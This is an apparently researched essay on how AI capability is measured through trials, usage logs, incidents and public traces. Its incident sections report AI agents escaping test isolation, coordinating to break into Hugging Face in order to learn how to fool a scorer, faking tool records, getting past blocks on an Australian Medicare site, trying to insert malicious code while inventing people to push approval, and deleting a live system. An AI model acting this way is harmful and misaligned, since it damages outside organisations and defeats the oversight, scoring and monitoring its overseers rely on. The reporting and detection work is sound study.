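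People who choose to use AI tools can differ greatly from those who don't, even before they start using them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters of AI tools had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before adopting them. In a simple comparison of the two groups, that difference would have looked like an effect of the tools. A randomised trial assigns the system by chance, so on average the groups do not differ beforehand.

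A trial measures the effect of what researchers assign, which is often access to a tool rather than its use. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that assigned 238 doctors one of two AI scribes or neither. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Doctors with a scribe used it in only 30–34% of visits, and about 15% of them never used it. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), and the other had no clear effect.

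The 9.5% saving is the effect of offering doctors the scribe. They used it in a third of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, the saving in them was roughly 30%. A hospital deciding whether to buy the scribe needs the 9.5% figure. The 30% figure is closer to what the scribe can do, but it is less reliable because doctors chose which visits to use it in.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

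*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with difficult laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols or teaching. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

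Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%.

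So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of people without AI finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

The result also does not carry over to later models. The models of mid-2025 often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer such errors. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could enable, or of what models could do with better tools built around them.

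The participants may also have missed some of what the models could offer. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. More practice might have helped, although those who used AI most did no better at growing cells.

It is unclear whether experts would gain more or less than these novices. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a more precise question, but also needs less help. Lobentanzer describes a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, and the least experienced workers gained most. In laboratory work, experts might gain more if beginners cannot tell good advice from bad. The novice trial also supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so success would not have shown that a novice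 could carry out the whole project alone.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR's first trial with programmers, in early 2025, is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the tools it tested. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. That mistake is the trial's more durable finding, since it casts doubt on any productivity figure based on users' own impressions.

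METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

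Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or 27.5 of the 100 hours in total. If the programmer leaves those three out of the trial, it finds a saving of only 5%. Random assignment gives the right answer for the seven tasks it covered, but that answer is far too low for the programmer's work as a whole.

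METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to accept tasks without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts for the missing developers and tasks and gets a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. It uses assumptions chosen to favour a large speedup, so the 20% indicates how much selection might have lowered the measured speedup and is not a best estimate.

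Because these trials have become hard to run, METR has tried easier methods. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave speedups of 1.5 to 13 times. But the time without AI was not measured, and the records cover only work that people chose to give the agent. If AI does ten hours of a 40-hour week's work 13 times as fast,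 the week's work still takes about 31 hours, an overall speedup of 1.3.

### From more code to more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 merged pull requests before the order to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

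Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates for the effect of adoption itself, and one of those was not statistically significant. Since the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

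The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the company did not reach its target by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance. Still, a merged pull request was weaker evidence of quality in 2026 than in 2024, because a person was less likely to have reviewed it. Human reviewers can catch problems that tests miss. Code maintainers, for example, rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

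These records also reveal little about which AI model was best. Output rose after each of three new model releases, but the researchers found an equally large effect when they tested August 2025, a month with no release. The company was using more AI every month, so comparing output before and after any date would have shown a rise.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at stages closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

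| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits thus rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. A simplified version, with equal weights, is

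Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the output of the stage that AI speeds up, H is the human work that has to follow, such as reviewing and testing, and Y is the finished product. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If all three quantities start at 1 and A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. The researchers derived the elasticity from the same declining pattern that it is meant to explain, so the formula shows that human bottlenecks could produce the pattern, not that they did.

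Other explanations may account for part of the decline. A team that releases a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without releasing more often. The sample also changes down the table, because the researchers could calculate the growth in releases only for the minority of developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. For OpenAI's Codex, the figure for releases is based on about 3,000 adopters, compared with 41,000 for commits.

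The figures are also averages of each developer's own percentage change, and less active developers gained more. If one person goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. A 180% average gain therefore doesn't mean that adopters together produced 180% more.

The doubling of pull requests at one company is compatible with the small rise in releases on GitHub, since pull requests come before the slower stages. The study by He and colleagues did not measure what the added code achieved for customers. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Neither result shows a limit on what the models can do, because software will appear slowly if people take a week to approve a change, however good the code is.

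### Evidence for letting a system act

Employers also decide whether an AI system may act or only advise. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 22 language-model systems that help engineers keep online services running. Fourteen only gave advice, which a person then carried out. Six could investigate a fault themselves but not change anything. Two could make changes, within tight restrictions. The survey grades tests of such systems by what they support, as follows.

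| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has tested | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | Tests on public or constructed data | Which system is more accurate on those data |
| E2 | Past incidents from a real service, analysed afterwards | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A user study or actual deployment | That people use the system |
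| E4 | A controlled comparison in a live service | Whether the service recovers better, and what harm the system does |

Neither of the two systems that could make changes had E4 evidence. One had been evaluated in a user study and the other in simulated services. Evidence is therefore limited where mistakes would do the most harm, partly because an operator needs a live trial to know whether a system can be trusted to make changes, but must already trust it somewhat to run one. Zhao and colleagues also grade each component separately. A company can truthfully say that its AI diagnostic tool runs in production when only the part that collects data does, and the diagnosis has been tested only on old incidents.

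Developers in other industries also limit how much their agents do without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that practitioners deliberately limited them because reliability was their main problem.

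Ritchie and colleagues see these limits as a sign of what the models cannot do. In their test, the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop. That failure rate is a good reason to supervise an agent, and it is consistent with the survey. But a cautious operator would impose the same limits on a much better system. If a single mistake could take a payment service offline, it may be sensible to limit even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time to ten steps at a time.

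### What usage logs measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own logs to argue that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This shows that people had room to delegate more, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much room is left. The staff may also have become better at using the tool while the tool improved.

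Anthropic also compares the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches in which it works without a new message from the user, with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, while the horizon was nearly five hours. This comparison is much weaker evidence of an overhang, because METR's horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works.

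Changes in users' trust and habits affect the logs and are easy to mistake for changes in capability. Latent Space reports from the same data that new users let Claude Code act without asking permission about 20% of the time, while experienced users did so more than 50% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it almost twice as often. Perhaps they had stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something looked wrong, so a rise in interruptions need not mean that the agent was getting worse. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

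OpenAI's logs show how differently people can use one product. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran Codex for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running nonstop. This was nearly 88% more than in early April. OpenAI's staff also used Codex much more intensively than outside customers did. Staff may have had better models, but they also had colleagues who built the tool and probably less reason to limit their spending. An analyst who looked only at outside customers would have missed how much work some people could give Codex.

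Those 71 hours measure activity and don't show how much of the work was good. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

A count of completed tasks can rank AI systems in the wrong order of capability, because it also depends on how much people use each system. Suppose an office has 100 tasks and two systems. The first would succeed at 90 of the tasks, but staff give it only five because a regulator requires a person to sign off every result. The second would succeed at 50, and staff give it 60 because it is cheap and familiar. If the assigned tasks are typical, the first system completes four or five and the second about 30. To compare their capability, an observer needs to know how many tasks staff gave each system,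 how many of those succeeded, and why staff kept the others back. Even then, the comparison may be misleading if staff gave the first system unusually hard or easy tasks.

Outsiders rarely have a developer's logs, so they can count only the AI use that people declare. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source software for explicit signs that AI had helped to write a change. The share of changes with these signs rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The share was 4.13% for the first half of 2026, whereas an analysis of fifteen large projects that looked for two kinds of sign instead of four had found less than 1%. Both figures are lower bounds on real use, because programmers can paste in AI-written code without saying so. Part of the rise may reflect tools that disclose AI use automatically or projects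 that have begun to ask for disclosure.

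## Incidents and traces seen from outside

Outsiders sometimes learn what an AI system can do when it does something its developer did not intend, such as breaking into another company's network. Such an incident sets a lower bound on the system's capability under real conditions, with the safeguards then in place. It can also be better evidence than a simulated attack, because the target is a real network with real staff.

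The amount of damage an AI system causes is a poor measure of its skill. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that set out to fix a routine bug in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which required permission but little ability, and caused a 13-hour outage.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code. Agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

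Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes what the company could see as the victim of an attack. It had recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and published a technical report on 26 August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who had spent six days at OpenAI, published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

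| Question | Hugging Face's account, 16 July | Accounts based on OpenAI's internal records, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents? | Unknown | OpenAI, during a test |
| Which model? | Unknown, perhaps a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one | An unreleased research model for about 95% of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% |
| How many agents? | A "swarm" of unknown size | About 700, out of 1,200 that shared a message board |
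| When did it start? | Over a weekend | Agents began to coordinate on 8 July and broke in on 11 July |
| Why? | Not stated | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

The breach supports the claim that several hundred agents, most running an unreleased model and all without the usual cyber safeguards, gained deep access to a technology company's network within two days of finding their first working login details. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

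The result applies to the group, not to a single agent. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A benchmark that successfully kept its agents apart would not have measured what they could do as a group.

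Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had a security team. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because of some unexpected process at OpenAI, and the team shut out the rest on 13 July. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how long the attack would have lasted against that team, or of whether a faster team could have stopped it.

It also doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues could not check it because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not include the effectiveness of safeguards.

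### How the account of the motive changed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. A week later Fortune (2026) also reported they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The agents' messages and written reasoning conflicted with these accounts.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. Within hours of starting to share messages, they worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

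Whether the agents succeeded depends on their motive. They succeeded if they wanted to get into the network, but if they wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, they had found nothing useful by the time most of them stopped. The logs also show that they spent days on an obstacle that did not exist. Someone who knew only about the break-in would have missed this and seen a very capable attacker.

The revised account is better supported than the first, but it also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to search and summarise about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the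 attacking agents had faked, although all the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, agreed on the questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigations to cover both questions, according to The Decoder, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

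### Warnings inside OpenAI

The internal records also contained warnings that no outsider could have seen. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had begun leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages. A security alert on 27 June led staff to find similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the store, and they took it offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

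OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the message board's significance. A developer with access to internal logs can therefore still miss an incident. OpenAI traced the attack only after another alert on 19 July, which came from separate activity by later agents on its own systems. If those agents had not triggered that alert, the company might have taken much longer to discover the attack.

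### Incidents without a denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. The Hugging Face breach has several possible denominators. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) took part, as did over 90% of those active once the attack was under way. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so participants made up at most 3.5% of the total. None of these percentages is the probability that an agent doing ordinary work would attack a company.

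AISI's *Incident Report* provides a clearer denominator, 122 runs of a cyber exercise in July 2026 involving seven models. In 10 of them (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

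The average hides a large difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

Even these shares are hard to apply to other settings. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

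The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages, accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's behaviour could therefore add several runs to the count, so an ordinary confidence interval for the 21% would be too narrow. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The 8.2% is best read as the share of runs affected in one unusual exercise.

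Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted were attempts, and the most serious ones failed. They are better evidence of what a model would try than of what it could achieve. Unlike a failed benchmark task, a failed attempt in public shows which defence worked. In this case the defence was a careful reviewer, and AISI admits that several outcomes depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

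A very large denominator can mislead as much as a small one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI searched billions of test and training runs for earlier incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by October. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rate below one in a million, but most of those runs probably gave the agent no way to reach an outside system and no reason to try. The numerator was also incomplete, because OpenAI was still working through about 50 petabytes of records.

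### Late reports and silence

One incident found in that search took place in June, when an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past repeated blocks on an Australian government website with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

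The agent got in on 18 June (19 June in Australia), and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days later. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there checked the inbox only once a day and saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government made the breach public on 24 September, more than three months after it happened. Google likewise took until September to confirm a breach that had occurred during a test in May.

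Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. An analyst who checked official announcements in August would have found nothing about it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September but left out the Medicare case, which it already knew about. Under OpenAI's reporting rules, cases that affect outside organisations go on a slower track. There are good security reasons for this, but it means the incidents outsiders most need to know about may appear last.

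A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that no incidents have happened. If each incident has an independent 5% chance of being reported, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that 20 incidents produce no report. It would take 59 incidents to bring that chance below 5%. A lack of reports is even more likely if one decision covers many incidents. Suppose a single company is responsible for all the incidents and will report either all of them or none. If it has a 5% chance of reporting them, the chance of no report is 95%, however many incidents there are.

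Nobody has measured the reporting rate, and it changes over time. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents. If such a law raised the reporting rate from 5% to 20%, the number of reports would quadruple even if the systems behaved as before. Public incidents are also not a random sample. The Hugging Face attack involved thousands of actions and set off the victim's alarms, while the Medicare agent set off none that anyone noticed. Systems that are good at avoiding detection will tend to be missing from the public record, so it is an especially poor basis for setting an upper bound on capability.

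### Attribution and developers' own accounts

An incident is evidence about a particular system only if observers know which system was responsible. Hugging Face could tell that it was dealing with AI agents, but the two possible sources it suggested were both wrong. If analysts had attributed the attack to an open-weight model, they would have concluded that anyone could download a model capable of it.

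The eventual attribution was unusually strong because two companies' records matched. OpenAI found Hugging Face login details in files its agents had stored, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced because the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Even so, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, unaware that its agents were the attackers.

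Knowing that the models were OpenAI's did not establish which model had done what. OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model". It also cited AISI's results for models like Sol and said the incident implied that such abilities apply in the real world. The later reports attributed most of the attack to the unreleased model. Agents using Sol ran code on a Hugging Face worker, but they did so by reproducing a method that the unreleased model had already used. This shows that Sol could exploit a known route into a real network, which is a lesser capability than the first statement suggested.

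Outsiders can verify less when only the developer has records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. Some security researchers doubted how autonomous the attack had been. They also complained that Anthropic had published no technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that others could use to look for the same group or check the account.

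Those doubts do not show that Anthropic was wrong. The company could see how its model was used, and most of its critics could not. It also admitted that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed login details that did not work. But a developer may benefit from a report that makes its model look powerful and its security team alert. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of capability. If people chose the targets and decided when to go further, the AI might have achieved little without the 10–20% of the work they did.

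### Searching for traces in public sources

Some researchers want to look for signs of AI activity without waiting for a company or government to report an incident. *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, examines whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. Bollinger and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety. They identified 12 kinds of trace and rated how feasible each is to monitor and how useful it would be for detection.

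| Usefulness | High feasibility | Medium feasibility | Low feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Transcripts shared by users; output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | Network traffic to companies that run AI models; explanations that hide what a system is doing | Unexpected outside connections or copies of a system |
| Medium | Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings; public code and leaked access keys; incident databases | Suppliers' security records; statistical fingerprints of agents' infrastructure; unusual chains of decisions | |
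| Low | | Continuous activity at a speed no person could match | |

The study rated only two kinds of trace high on both counts. It still lists unexpected connections and copies among its three priorities, and says monitoring them would not depend on help from AI developers or national security agencies. But its table rates this as highly feasible only for someone with regulatory access, so independent monitors may find it harder than the summary suggests.

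The ratings are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. Bollinger and colleagues say their methods are exploratory and that nobody has validated them against real incidents, because they were looking for a kind of incident with no confirmed cases. They also accept that nobody can detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone, since many of the most informative records belong to private companies.

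The Hugging Face breach three weeks later is a rough test of these ideas. The agents' effort was far out of proportion to their goal, which fits one of the two traces the study rated most highly. But Hugging Face didn't know the goal, so it couldn't notice the mismatch. Monitoring traffic to AI providers probably wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI was running the models itself. The agents did leave some public traces, including results they posted to Hugging Face repositories. Someone might have found these, but working out what they meant would have been much harder.

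AI systems that run entirely on their owner's computers leave fewer traces than those that use a cloud service. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge this but still call traffic to a small number of cloud providers the most reliable point of detection, because they assume that advanced reasoning has to pass through them. That assumption is already doubtful, since Hugging Face analysed the attack on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after commercial providers' safeguards had blocked its requests. An attacker with enough hardware could also run such a model locally, and monitoring traffic to cloud providers would not detect it.

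### Conversations that users make public

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects one of the most highly rated kinds of trace. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches conversations users have shared publicly for signs that an AI system schemed, deceived someone or ignored instructions. Bollinger and colleagues report that it has documented hundreds of incidents in real use. They regard these as possible precursors to a loss of control, not as confirmed examples. A member of the centre was the study's expert adviser and helped shape its recommendations, so the study's high rating of the method is not fully independent.

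Shared transcripts have advantages over tests. They come from ordinary use, cover tasks evaluators would not think of, and are available to people without access to a developer's systems. They can show that a type of behaviour happens at all, which is enough to justify a closer look or a controlled test.

Transcripts alone are weak evidence of capability. A transcript may omit earlier instructions that explain the system's behaviour, and a user can edit or invent one. If an agent writes that it has deleted a file or contacted another system, a reader needs the record of its actions to know whether it did. Deception in a transcript mostly shows that the system tends to deceive. To judge how well it deceives people, a researcher would need to know how often it tried and how often someone believed it.

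A collection like this also cannot measure how common the behaviour is, because users mostly share conversations that seem strange or alarming rather than dull ones. Suppose that in a year the number of conversations doubles, and the fraction of odd ones that people post doubles too. Four times as many conversations will then be added to the collection each year, even if the systems are no more likely to misbehave. A developer could correct for this by searching a random sample of its own logs, but an outsider has only the public posts.

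## How to combine different kinds of evidence

An observer may know how many chips a developer has, how its AI system scored on a benchmark, one real project the system finished and one test it failed. To combine these, the observer can estimate each observation's likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation would be if a claim about the system were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

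### A worked example

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on making AI systems' forecasts easier to check, derives the rule for using these ratios from Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. An observer can multiply the ratios for several observations together if the observations are conditionally independent, meaning that one observation leaves the probability of another unchanged, both among capable systems and among incapable ones.

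Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new system can do a certain kind of software project. The numbers in this example are invented. The analyst starts with a probability of 20%, perhaps because one in five comparable systems could do it, and then learns three things.

| Observation | Probability if the system is capable | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has a large data centre | 80% | 40% | 2 |
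| The system scores well on a benchmark | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| The system finishes one real project | 50% | 10% | 5 |

If the three are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 10, which is a probability of 91%.

However, the benchmark score and the finished project might share a cause. If the system's training data contained solutions to both, an incapable system that did well on the benchmark would also be more likely to finish the project. Suppose its chance of finishing is one in three instead of one in ten, while a capable system's chance is still 50%. Given the benchmark score, the finished project then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The two observations have a combined ratio of 6 instead of 20, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability that the system is capable is 75%.

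Suppose the system fails another test, which an incapable system would certainly fail. How much this lowers the probability that the system is capable depends on how often a capable system would fail the test too.

| | Before the test | After failing a test that capable systems fail half the time | After failing a test that capable systems fail 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier evidence is independent | 91% | 83% | 33% |
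| The benchmark and project share causes | 75% | 60% | 13% |

Two analysts could agree about everything the system did and still give probabilities of 83% and 13%. To settle their disagreement, they would have to find out whether the successes had a common cause and how good the failed test was.

### Successes that share a cause

News coverage can make one observation look like many. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) separates reports from "evidence roots", the distinct observations behind them. A report that only relays an old observation should not change anyone's beliefs. For example, ten articles repeating OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face would have had one root. Investigators later reached a different conclusion about the motive.

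Even separate observations are dependent if they come from one source whose reliability is uncertain. Suppose a developer announces that its system has passed a test. An honest developer would always announce this if the system were capable, and 10% of the time if it were not, because of errors. But there is a 20% chance that the developer would announce success whatever the result. One announcement then has a ratio of about 3.6. A second announcement, about another test, raises the combined ratio only to 4.8, not to the almost 13 that multiplying 3.6 by itself would give. No number of announcements can raise it above 5, because they all depend on the same developer's honesty, so an outside check of one result could provide more evidence than many further announcements.

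Sources can also agree about something other than the claim being evaluated. Epoch AI's cross-checks at Huawei's Horinger site gave similar figures for electrical power, which made the power estimate more credible but did not show how many chips Huawei had installed.

A crude correction for dependence is to raise each ratio to a power below 1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this because multiplying the ratios of dependent observations counts some of the evidence twice. In the example above, an exponent of about 0.6 would reduce the combined ratio from 20 to 6. The exponent is hard to choose, however. The paper chose its exponent using a sample of forecasting questions, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI systems whose true capabilities are known. Analysts will usually do better to identify what the observations have in common, such as training data,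 a harness or a source, and estimate how much the second observation adds to the first.

### How much a failure counts

How much a failed test reveals about a system's capability depends mostly on how often a capable system would have failed the same test. Saying that a system failed despite extensive testing leaves out this rate. Better prompts, tools and training lower the rate and make a failure more informative.

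An evaluator could estimate the chance that a test misses a hidden ability by running the test on systems known to have one, such as password-locked models. If the test found the ability in 19 of 20 such models, the estimated chance of a miss would be 5%. With only 20 models, though, the true chance could be over 20%. An ability that researchers have locked on purpose may also be easier or harder to find than one that is hidden for another reason.

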